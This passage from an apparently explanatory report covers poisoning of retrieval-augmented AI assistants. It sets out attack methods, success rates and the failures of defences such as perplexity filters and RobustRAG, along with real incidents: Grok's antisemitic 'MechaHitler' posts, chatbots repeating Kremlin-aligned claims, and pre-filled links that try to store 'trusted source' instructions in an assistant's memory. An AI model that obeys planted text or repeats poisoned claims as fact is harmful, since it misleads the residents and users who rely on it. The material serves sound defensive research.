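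| Planted text | Share of the five places filled | Questions answered as the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the question but makes no false claim | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters tuned to the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| False claim, not adapted to the retriever | 48% | 69% |
| Designed to meet both conditions | 96% | 97% |

The third row should worry an operator most, because false passages that weren't specially written to be retrieved still filled about half the places and usually changed the answer.

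In a real system the document must also get into the corpus, so the chance of success is a product of three terms:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{enters})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{enters})\times P(\text{answer changes}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

Suppose the charity's editors catch nine out of ten false pages, the retriever selects a surviving page for 60% of the relevant questions, and the model follows it 80% of the time. The chance that a false page affects the answer to a relevant question is then 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 4.8%. Laboratory experiments usually place the documents in the corpus directly, which sets the first term to 1, so their success rates apply only to pages that have already passed the editors. The 4.8% is also for a single page, and an attacker can submit another if the editors reject it.

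### What the attacker knows and can edit

Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a few texts but can't read the corpus or query the model. They tested the attack with and without knowledge of the retriever's internal settings. With their default model, both versions succeeded on 97% of the Wikipedia questions, so keeping the retriever secret would not have reduced the success rate. As evidence that attackers can get write access, they cite an earlier estimate that someone could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

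Other attacks assume the attacker has more knowledge or access. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 of them. None requires access to the model's internals, six require access to the retriever's, and one requires access to the contents of the corpus. Ten require the attacker to know the target question in advance, and this assumption is the most likely to fail when people phrase their own questions.

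Some attackers can also learn how the assistant retrieves documents by using it. In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a test system to repeat the passages it had retrieved, then trained a copy of its retriever on them. In a pilot in March 2025, ChatGPT with web search also reproduced its retrieved text word for word. Showing an assistant's sources benefits residents, but it also lets attackers see which documents rank well.

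### Wrong answers to chosen questions

*PoisonedRAG*, first released as a preprint in 2024, is the founding result in this field. The researchers tested 100 questions on each of three collections, which held 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. For each question, GPT-4 supplied a wrong answer, and the researchers planted five texts supporting it. When Google's PaLM 2 answered the questions and the attacker had no knowledge of the retriever, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of questions in the three collections. The abstract gives a success rate of 90%. Across all eight models and both versions of the attack, success ranged from 74% to 99%.

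The millions of other texts offered little protection because the model saw almost none of them. On the Wikipedia questions, planted texts filled an average of 4.8 of the five places in the prompt, leaving almost no correct information to counter them. The attack succeeded less often when the prompt included more than five passages.

Later attacks needed only one document per question. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) describes two from 2025. CorruptRAG portrays the sources that give the correct answer as outdated. Its developers reported success rates of 95% and 97% for its two versions. *One Shot Dominance* presents AuthChain, which supports the false claim with a chain of apparent evidence and authoritative language.

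Korn then tested CorruptRAG on GPT-5-mini with 921 questions for which the retriever normally found the correct evidence. The prompt held ten passages, of which at most one was planted. In an ordinary RAG system, the attack changed 81.9% of the answers that had been correct without it. In the most resistant design, where the model uses code to work through a much larger set of material on the topic, the attack changed 24.4%. Both designs answered about 92% of questions correctly without an attack, so the extra resistance did not reduce accuracy.

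A third design gave each passage to a separate copy of the model and had the copies debate. It left 41.4% of questions unanswered even without an attack, although Korn notes that differences from the original version may be part of the reason.

Korn also planted plainly written contradictions that weren't designed to rank highly or discredit other sources. In three of the four designs, most of CorruptRAG's advantage over these came from how it framed the dispute, not from better retrieval. A filter that checks only for manipulated rankings would miss this framing. The attacker in these tests didn't know which design the system used, and one who did might succeed more often than 24.4% of the time.

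### From one wrong answer to a changed norm

All of these attacks produce a wrong answer to a question the attacker chose beforehand, which is a factual error, not a norm shift. To show that a norm had changed, researchers would need to find a shift in the answers to many questions that the attacker didn't individually target.

*FlippedRAG* targeted positions instead of facts, though still one question at a time. For 30 contested questions, Chen and colleagues altered a few existing documents that already supported the attacker's side so that the retriever would rank them higher. Depending on the model and retriever, 30% to 57% of answers moved towards that side, compared with 7% to 10% that moved between two runs of the unaltered system. The effect is well above this run-to-run variation, but with 30 questions a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points. The attack works mainly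 by changing which arguments reach the model, much as adding accurate but one-sided documents does.

In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to shift answers across whole topics. They generated up to 40 questions on each of more than 80 topics and altered five documents per topic. Answers moved by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour). Because the measure counts movement in either direction, answers from the unaltered system also differed by about 0.24 between runs. The researchers subtract this to get a net effect of about 0.25. With a signed average like the stance score, random movements would have cancelled out.

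The best evidence of a shift across many questions comes from Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiscourseFlip*. They built a network of related subjects around each of 40 topics, with one question per subject, or 5,843 in all. They then planted ten documents per topic in a collection of about 679,000 passages and tested two 8-billion-parameter models.

| Retriever | Questions with a planted document in the prompt | Answers that moved towards the attacker's side |
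|---|---|---|
| BGE | 39–44% | 27–33% |
| DPR | 21–23% | 14–18% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 13–16% | 12–14% |

Some of this movement is noise. In the same experiment, an older attack got its documents into the prompt for only about 1% of questions with the Qwen retriever, yet 5% to 6% of answers counted as moved. Subtracting about 5 points from each figure in the last column gives a rough estimate of the real effect, which for the Qwen retriever is perhaps half of the measured movement.

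The attack also needed only ten documents per topic. An average topic had 146 questions, so planting five documents for each question, as *PoisonedRAG* does, would take 730. Most of the affected questions don't mention the attacker's real subject. To spread the idea that the stock market is in an AI bubble, for example, an attacker could influence answers about individual companies and the dot-com crash. A county that tested its assistant only by asking whether the shared-household rule is fair could miss planted documents about lodgers, overcrowding and rent arrears.

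Poisoning can also change what an assistant recommends. *Deep-research agents*, which run many web searches and write a report, often rely on the same few Reddit and Wikipedia pages for a subject. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that a short addition to one such page can make agents promote the attacker's choice in answers to many questions, on subjects from investments to restaurants. The attacker doesn't need to know how users will phrase their questions.

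Three attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark aim to make an assistant refuse any question that contains a chosen word. On one collection their success rates were 99%, 35% and 0%, and the most successful assumes that the attacker knows both the corpus and the retriever. A successful attack would shift the assistant's norms towards refusing too much. The experiments described here don't measure whether planted documents can lead an assistant to help with harmful requests.

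### What happens to readers

Three of these projects also tested whether the altered answers changed people's minds. In the *FlippedRAG* and *Topic-FlipRAG* experiments, 27 people used an unaltered assistant and 27 used a poisoned one. Everyone then rated their position on each topic, with higher scores meaning more support.

| Topic | Scale | Attacker's side | Unaltered assistant | Poisoned assistant |
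|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms | 1 to 7 | For | 4.88 | 5.55 |
| Corporate income tax | 1 to 7 | Against | 3.59 | 2.70 |
| Medical aid in dying | 1 to 7 | Against | 4.70 | 2.66 |
| Becoming vegetarian | 0 to 1 | For | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Colonising space | 0 to 1 | Against | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The first three rows come from *FlippedRAG*, and their differences remain statistically significant after Holm's adjustment for testing three topics. But neither experiment measured opinions before participants used the assistant, so the groups may already have differed. The gap on medical aid in dying is probably too large for prior differences to explain all of it.

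The *DiscourseFlip* experiment is stronger because it randomly divided 81 students into three groups and measured their opinions about Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James before and after. Opinions stayed largely stable among students who used the unaltered assistant. Among those who used the poisoned one, about 52% moved towards the attacker's side, and the average shift was 23% to 24% of the scale.

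The third group used the poisoned assistant and looked for signs of manipulation. Gong and colleagues report that over 85% either noticed nothing or misidentified the target. On the Biden questions, however, 22% identified the target and another 52% suspected manipulation about something else, so roughly three-quarters were suspicious. About half were suspicious on the James questions. No group looked for manipulation in unaltered answers, so the experiment can't show how much of this suspicion the planted documents caused.

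All three experiments used short sessions in which participants asked about assigned topics. They show that poisoned answers can change people's opinions soon after they read them, but not how long the change lasts or how it compares with the effect of what people read elsewhere.

### What weakens an attack in practice

Real systems split documents into passages, which can cut a planted text in two, and users rarely type the exact question an attacker expected. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier attacks became much weaker under these conditions. On one set of questions, AuthChain, the strongest of the four compared, succeeded 54% of the time. Rewording the questions as well reduced the earlier attacks' success by a further 40% to 50%.

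The researchers then trained a small language model to write planted texts that survive splitting and rewording. With one short text per question, the attack succeeded 88% of the time on the same questions, and rewording lowered that rate by only about 7%. The success rate stayed between 86% and 92% when other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the answers. An operator who tests a system only with older attacks could therefore conclude that it is much safer than it is.

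*Confundo* also made answers to contested questions more negative. With one 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of negative answers from 6% to 60%, while *FlippedRAG* and *Topic-FlipRAG* raised it to at most 10%. Software classified the answers by sentiment, not position, so an answer that supports banning a product because it is dangerous may count as negative. The low figures for the older attacks therefore don't contradict the results in their own papers, which also came from easier conditions.

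Correct material in the corpus gives more protection. Zhang and colleagues made a medium and a large expansion of each of five standard collections by adding texts that contain the correct answers. The table shows the results for the Wikipedia questions, which GPT-4o-mini answered from five passages each. For CorruptRAG, it shows the version written as fluent prose.

| Collection | PoisonedRAG: success | PoisonedRAG: places filled, of five | CorruptRAG: success | CorruptRAG: places filled, of five |
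|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 4.8 | 88% | 4.8 |
| Medium expansion | 11% | 2.4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Large expansion | 3% | 1.0 | 20% | 0.9 |

The numbers of places follow from the benchmark's retrieval scores. Those scores also imply that the benchmark planted five texts per question for both attacks, although CorruptRAG originally used one. For most questions, retrieval from the original collection returned only one correct text. Adding more correct texts pushed some planted texts out of the prompt and gave the model something to compare with the rest.

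CorruptRAG filled slightly fewer places than PoisonedRAG in the expanded collections but succeeded far more often, because each of its texts was more persuasive. Its success in the large expansions ranged from 12% to 44% across the five collections, so adding material reduced the danger but did not remove it. As with one-sided documents, the number of passages on each subject matters more than the size of the corpus. If only one passage explains the shared-household rule, that subject is much easier to poison than one covered by a dozen passages.

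The benchmark's attacks were also less successful in conversations of several turns, where the software rewrites each question before searching, and against a system that skips retrieval when it isn't needed. But more complicated designs weren't safer in general, since planted texts written for simple systems also worked in many of the advanced ones.

### How existing defences performed

Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences on the original collections, where attacks are strongest. The table gives the attacks' success rates on the Wikipedia questions, and its last column covers an attack that plants instructions to make the assistant refuse.

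| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | Planted refusal instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 85% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 83% | 88% |
| Perplexity filter, which looks for unnatural text | 60% | 89% | 85% |
| Norm filter, another detection method | 61% | 89% | 85% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 7% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 69% | 8% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 53% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 1% |

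The two filters did almost nothing, since fluent false text looks like any other text. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which change how the model handles the passages, stopped most planted instructions but far fewer false claims. An operator who tested them only with planted instructions would overestimate how well they protect against false claims.

TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the model answers, did best by a wide margin. However, it lowered accuracy from 99% without a defence to 82% in a test where the attack had failed completely. Zhang and colleagues tested it on all 15 collections and still consider its protection limited.

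Defences built for factual questions may not protect the positions an assistant takes. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, which works well when one passage names a wrong person or date. Chen and colleagues found that *FlippedRAG* still moved 40% to 47% of answers when RobustRAG was in use. They attribute this to the many opinionated words and phrases in a slanted passage, some of which remain after the combining step. Gong and colleagues left RobustRAG out of the *DiscourseFlip* tests because methods that favour the majority view among the passages can make a one-sided answer more one-sided.

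### How far the results apply to current models

Most of these experiments used small or old models. Zhang and colleagues compared ten models that were current in early 2025 and found Anthropic's Claude the most resistant overall, but mainly to planted commands. Planted commands succeeded 65% of the time against Claude and 83% to 94% against the others. The fluent version of CorruptRAG, which contains false information instead of commands, succeeded 79% of the time against Claude and 85% to 95% against the others. This fits the developers' published rules, which are strictest about commands.

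The newest models in these poisoning experiments are GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025 and both vulnerable to a single planted document. The experiments don't cover the frontier models of late 2026, which may be better at spotting a suspicious source. The positions models take are less likely to have become safe from poisoning. In Yang and colleagues' tests, accurate but one-sided documents clearly shifted the positions of Claude Opus 4.8, a more recent model. An attacker could plant documents like these, which contain no false statements for a better model to catch.

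## What has been observed in deployed assistants

Most people who test commercial assistants ask questions and record the answers and the links beside them. A link may show only that the search found a page. The model may not have relied on that page, and might have given the same answer without it. In a laboratory, researchers can check this by adding a document and asking the same question again to see whether the answer changes. Testers of commercial assistants can rarely do this, because they control neither the web nor the assistant's search software.

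Links can also mislead readers about where an answer came from. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that the cited pages did not support about 11% of the factual claims in those summaries. The main issue in each case below is therefore whether outside content changed an assistant's behaviour or only appeared among its sources.

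### Grok and the posts it answered

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the explanation from Grok's developer, xAI. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated an "upstream code path", meaning software separate from the model. For 16 hours, the update left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

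The incident may not be a norm shift caused by other people's posts, because the update restored old instructions that xAI had stopped using. Under these instructions, Grok was to understand a post's tone and reflect it in the reply, be unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, and write engaging, human-sounding replies. xAI concluded that these instructions led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

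*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

To separate the effect of the posts from that of the instructions, someone would need to test both the old and new instructions with ordinary posts and with extremist ones. xAI says it ran "multiple ablations" (tests that remove or change one part at a time) to find the lines responsible. It describes varying the instructions but not the posts, and gives no figures.

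Extremist posts were on X before the update and after xAI withdrew it, so the posts alone don't explain why the behaviour began and ended when it did. The new instructions alone may have been enough, since some of the Nazi references were unprompted. Or the posts and instructions may have caused the behaviour only in combination, because an instruction to mirror a post's tone does little harm without a hostile post to mirror. In that case, much of the effect is an interaction that can't be divided between the posts and the instructions.

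Other evidence about the cause is mixed. Grok's instructions are a plausible main cause, because xAI had blamed changes to them for two earlier incidents that Czopek describes, from February and May 2025. But Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which suggests that users' requests played a larger part. The later incident does show that a few lines of instructions can greatly change how an assistant treats outside text, but it doesn't show how much the same posts would have influenced Grok if its instructions had stayed the same.

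A smaller problem a week later is better evidence about retrieval. According to xAI's account, quoted in Willison (2025), Grok 4 has no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web and picked up the viral "MechaHitler" meme. The search is the likely source because xAI released Grok 4 the day after the incident, so the meme was very unlikely to be in its training data. When people asked what it thought about a topic, the model also searched for the views of xAI or Musk so that it could match them. xAI responded by instructing Grok to base its opinions on its own analysis and not to trust outside sources about its identity.

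### Topics that only one side has written about

No reliable page gives Grok's surname, so a joke became the best available match. Researchers call this a data void, a topic with so few reliable sources that unreliable ones dominate the search results. They first used the term for ordinary search engines. An assistant has the same weakness, but its user may see a single confident answer instead of a page of doubtful links.

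The Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit, tested data voids directly in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It chose topics that Kremlin-aligned websites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover, and put questions about them to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and to Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims.

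| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |

The first row makes the problem look worse than it is, because it counts answers that repeated a claim even if they also warned against it. For example, when asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all 128 answers (0.70 × 0.28), and Mistral did so in about 34% (0.71 × 0.48).

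Mistral's answers to the Volnoye question also varied. The researchers asked it eight times, and the answers ranged from a statement that there was no evidence to a flat assertion that Russia had taken the village. A user who asked once could have received any of these.

The reports about Volnoye dated from July 2026, so the models almost certainly learned of the claim by searching. In that sense, outside content changed what they said, but it is less clear whether it changed a norm. An operator who wants disputed claims attributed would count a third of Mistral's answers as failures, but Mistral might drop the attribution just as often when the source is a Ukrainian ministry or a news agency. If so, the Kremlin-aligned pages supplied the false claims but did not cause Mistral's habit of repeating claims as fact. Testing this would require asking comparable questions about claims from other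 kinds of sources.

The study also shows that counting retrieved pages or links can give a wrong picture of which sources an assistant used. Claude retrieved more of the high-risk Russian sites than Mistral did but used fewer of them in its answers, so a count of retrieved pages would have made Claude look worse. Some of Claude's searches produced no citations, so a count of links would have missed some of its sources. The researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources it had used.

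The researchers then blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, in something close to a proper paired test. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other.

With so few answers, the test could have detected only a large effect. The clearest result those totals allow is three answers changing in one direction and none in the other, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in four. For the result to be significant at the 5% level, at least six of the 34 answers would have to change, all in the same direction, which is a difference of about 18 percentage points. The list may therefore have had a moderate effect that the test missed, or no effect, since a claim can remain on unlisted sites.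 The test shows that an operator can keep known sites out of the results, but whether doing so improves the answers is still unknown.

### Falsehoods that others have debunked

A test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, had much more favourable results. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026, and NPR put them to six chatbots and four search engines. Abu-Fadel reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. The search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages of results, or 15%.

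NPR judged search engines leniently, counting a failure only when every relevant link on the first page gave false information, so one accurate link was enough to pass. But the AI-written summaries above the search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries were mostly right, while Bing appeared to do worst, producing summaries for fewer than half of the questions and failing on most of those. So the test doesn't show that adding a language model to search always helps.

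NPR's 7% is roughly comparable to the share of answers in the data-void study that repeated a claim without flagging or contradicting it, which was about 28% for Claude (0.70 × 0.40) and 57% for Mistral (0.71 × 0.80). The two tests used different products and scoring rules, but the choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. One of NPR's questions asked why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv, when Russia had done it. Every chatbot caught the false premise. Reporters cover such a prominent event, so an assistant that searches for it will find accounts that contradict the false one. By contrast, hardly anyone outside Russian state media had written about Volnoye, because nothing had happened there to report.

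Research by Morgan Wack and others, which Abu-Fadel also describes, supports this explanation. Models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. The comparison is observational, and fact-checkers may choose stories that are better known or easier to disprove. Some of the benefit may also come from corrections in the training data rather than from retrieval. The models still rejected most of the unchecked stories, so a lack of coverage makes a false answer more likely but not certain.

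Neither test gives the rate that ordinary users experience. Google objected that NPR's questions were "rare" ones, and questions from known data voids are presumably rarer still. The overall rate depends on the mix:

$$\text{overall rate}=w\,r_{\text{void}}+(1-w)\,r_{\text{covered}}$$

Here *w* is the share of questions that fall into a void, and the two values of *r* are the failure rates inside and outside voids. An assistant that fails on 30% of questions in voids and 5% of the others has an overall failure rate of 5.5% if one question in 50 falls into a void, and 17.5% if half do.

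This matters for an imported library because operators often import one to fill gaps. The charity's documents are most useful to the county on subjects that the county's own rulebook doesn't cover, and nothing else in the corpus can contradict them on those subjects. An assistant with a narrow corpus may therefore encounter data voids much more often than a general chatbot that searches the web. The county can find these voids by listing the subjects for which every retrieved passage comes from the charity.

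A July 2026 study by the British think tank Demos produced results between those of the other two. Its researchers questioned five models in English, French and German about 50 false stories. The stories came from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group but was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner paramilitary group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that about 52% of answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way, and 16.6% endorsed them, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the material came from an organisation under sanctions.

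In one of the worst examples, GPT-4.1 mini used an article from the foundation as evidence that processed human flesh was being sent to Ukrainian warehouses and shops. An answer that supports the claim is stronger evidence of influence than a link alone, but the percentages still don't come from a comparison with and without the foundation's articles. The choice of models also limits the findings. OpenAI replied that it had retired the model, which had been available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the raw model tested from its finished product.

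### Deliberate grooming or missing coverage

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated arguments from the Pravda network a third of the time. The network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Researchers disagreed that year about why chatbots repeat such claims. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard blamed the network for flooding search results and web crawlers. Others call this tactic "grooming", which means publishing large amounts of material so that it enters a model's training data or its search results.

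Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates than NewsGuard. They put 13 questions to four chatbots from Manchester and Bern, asking each question four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

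Their main evidence for data voids is where the Pravda links appeared.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major outlets have debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims that closely match Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all three types. They also note that the Pravda sites copy and translate pro-Kremlin material on every subject, whether or not Western media cover it, which doesn't look like a strategy to target gaps in coverage.

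The table doesn't rule out grooming through search, though. A flood of pages would be most likely to reach the top of the results where there is little competition, which would produce the same pattern. In laboratory poisoning experiments, planted texts likewise succeeded much less often once the corpus held more correct material. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target particular gaps, and they describe their study as preliminary. A data void explains why a false page gets through, and grooming is one possible reason the page exists. An operator has to deal with the gap whether or not grooming produced the page.

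The same data suggest that citations can be a misleading measure of influence. Google's Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, yet never linked to a Pravda site. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links but rarely supported the claims. Across all four chatbots, only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Ranking the chatbots by their links would have made Copilot appear the most affected and Gemini among the least.

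There is more evidence that people are trying to influence assistants than that they succeed. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is my chatbot poisoned by disinformation?* (2026) describes a website that published a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days, under the name of a supposed American think tank. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm working for the Israeli government created the site. These figures don't measure how many of the assistants' answers changed.

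Trends over time can be just as hard to interpret when, as with Grok, two changes happen together. NewsGuard found that chatbots' rate of repeating false claims doubled between August 2024 and August 2025. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that during that year developers gave chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions. A chatbot that declines to answer can't repeat a false claim, so the rate could have risen even if web pages had no effect.

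### Citations that vary with wording and language

Larger audits have mostly measured what assistants cite. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, collected 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from four chatbots in five languages. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports that 18% of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for slanted questions and 24% for demands for evidence to support a fixed pro-Russian view.

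The wording of the question therefore affected which sources appeared. Some of this effect is unsurprising, because a user who asks for evidence of a Russian claim may get a Russian source. The audit measured only citations and found just two links to the Pravda network. It concludes that outsiders have too little data to tell whether large-scale grooming is happening.

The largest of these audits, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), covered Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election and analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search assistant and Google's AI Overviews. Sources that a hostile state owns or influences appeared in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. In a comparison with Sweden's election, the figure for Russian-language answers was 20.9%. The rate did not rise as the Latvian vote approached,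 and the Pravda network supplied only 1% of the citations to hostile sources. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources, not to a coordinated campaign.

These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, and the answers were generally factual. An assistant that searches in Russian will often find Russian state media, but on a well-covered topic it will usually find other accounts as well. Data voids may therefore explain false answers better than they explain citations. The one consistent weakness the audit found was that the assistants rarely told readers that a source was linked to a state. That is a failure for an operator who wants sources identified, though the study doesn't show that the sources themselves caused it.

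A difference between languages doesn't prove that retrieval is responsible. Policy Genome, which audits chatbots in several languages, found Russian state or state-linked media in the search results for 14 of 98 Russian answers and none of the 98 matching English ones. Its *Narrative Monitor* (2026) warns that these results don't prove that the model read or used the pages. It also found differences with web search switched off. In two of three test rounds, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus correctly confirmed in Russian that Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election, but denied it in English and Romanian. Without the run that excluded search, an auditor might have blamed the disagreement on foreign web pages. An operator who serves people in several languages therefore needs to test the assistant without retrieval in each language.

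### Instructions that businesses try to store in memory

Ordinary businesses also try to influence assistants, sometimes through memory instead of search results. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on web links that open a user's assistant with a request already filled in, often placed behind buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Besides asking for a summary, the request includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Over 60 days of checking links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 different such prompts from 31 real businesses in 14 industries, including health and finance. Some of the businesses had used freely available tools to make the links.

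Developers' rules against obeying instructions in web pages help less against pre-filled requests, which arrive as though the user had typed them. The user may not remember clicking the button that pre-filled the request, and can remove a saved instruction only by finding it among the assistant's stored memories.

Microsoft illustrated the method with an invented website, which an assistant stored in its memory as a trusted source. It did not measure whether any of the companies' prompts changed later answers, and it does not report how many people clicked the links. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The harms it describes, such as a finance chief choosing the wrong supplier, are hypothetical. Measuring the real effect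 would require a paired test of how often an assistant names a company with and without that company's instruction in its memory.

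## Shared knowledge bases and federated retrieval

Some organisations let their assistants search each other's documents. They can copy everything into a shared knowledge base, but privacy law, contracts or commercial interests often prevent this. Federated retrieval lets each organisation keep its documents on its own systems and send out only the passages that match a question. Suppose the county benefits office joins such a network with two neighbouring counties, the housing charity and a landlords' association.

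### How a federated search works

*C-FedRAG* (Addison, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early design. Each member splits and indexes its own documents in advance. When a resident asks a question, a central program called the orchestrator sends it to all or some of the members. Each member that receives it searches its own index and returns its best passages. The orchestrator pools these, a reranking model scores each one against the question, and a single language model answers from the highest-scoring few. Members never communicate directly.

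The researchers tested the design on yes/no/maybe medical questions, with four collections spread over two simulated sites. Each collection supplied eight passages, and the orchestrator kept eight of the 32. Llama-3-8B answered 72.5% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 70.9% when one database held all four collections and 59.8% without retrieval. Keeping the documents apart therefore did not reduce accuracy. But when the model could search only the medical textbooks, its accuracy fell to 46.0%, well below its score without retrieval, so even a reputable collection can make answers worse if it doesn't suit the questions.

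A more recent system, which Stripelis, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Federated Intelligence Retrieval*, built with the Flower software framework, follows the same steps but merges the results differently. It scores a passage by its position *i* in its own member's list, apparently counting from zero:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{60+i+1}$$

Every member's best passage then scores 1/61 and its second-best 1/62, however relevant the passages are. In the test, a textbook collection of 126,000 snippets would get as many places in the prompt as a PubMed collection of 23.9 million. C-FedRAG's reranker compares all the passages directly, so one member could fill every place in the prompt.

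Other recent work focuses on different problems. *Federated Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) divides current approaches into those that choose which members to query and those that protect private documents.

### What secure hardware does and doesn't prove

The orchestrator handles passages from every member, so both systems run it inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The hardware also provides attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program is running. The charity can use this proof to check that the orchestrator is the agreed program and not a modified copy that saves the charity's files.

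Neither protection depends on the passages' content. If the charity's page gives last year's income limit, the hardware still keeps the wrong figure confidential and proves that the agreed program processed it. Stripelis and colleagues designed their system to withstand a prying or compromised server and attackers on the network, but their list of threats doesn't include a member that supplies misleading or one-sided documents.

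Confidentiality can make a norm shift harder to investigate. C-FedRAG hides the retrieved passages from the orchestrator's operator as well as from the other members. If the county's assistant began refusing to discuss appeals, the county might not be able to find out which passages had reached the prompt. Members that want to trace such changes need some record to leave the sealed environment, such as each passage's owner and version number.

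### What a shared system changes

Palanisamy and colleagues point out that in a federated system no single party can fully see the members' data or how each member searches it. The county can't read the landlords' association's collection before connecting to it or keep a copy for later comparison. It can rerun its probe set with one member switched off at a time, but the remaining collections may change between runs.

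Edits also spread faster in a federation. When the county imports a library, it holds a copy and can delay the next update. Federated passages come from each member's live index, so one edit by the charity can change the answers of all five members' assistants within minutes. The county couldn't detect this by comparing its assistant with its neighbours' assistants, because those would have changed too.

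The merging rule determines whose material reaches the answer. Suppose a resident asks whether the shared-household rule is fair, and the reranker scores each member's three best passages as follows.

| Member | Best passage | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing charity | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| The county | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Northern neighbour | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Southern neighbour | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
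| Landlords' association | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

If the prompt holds five passages chosen by relevance alone, the charity supplies three, and the southern neighbour and the landlords supply none. With a cap of one passage per member, each member supplies one, and the charity's share falls from 60% to 20%. The Flower system's formula would have the same effect here, because the five members' best passages tie for first place.

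The cap replaces passages scoring 0.93 and 0.90 with ones scoring 0.84 and 0.81. If the question were about the charity's own hostels, the charity's second and third passages might be exactly what the resident needs. Limiting each member to one passage also doesn't guarantee balance. If four of the five members oppose the rule, the assistant will still receive four arguments against it and one in favour.

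### Fake and colluding members

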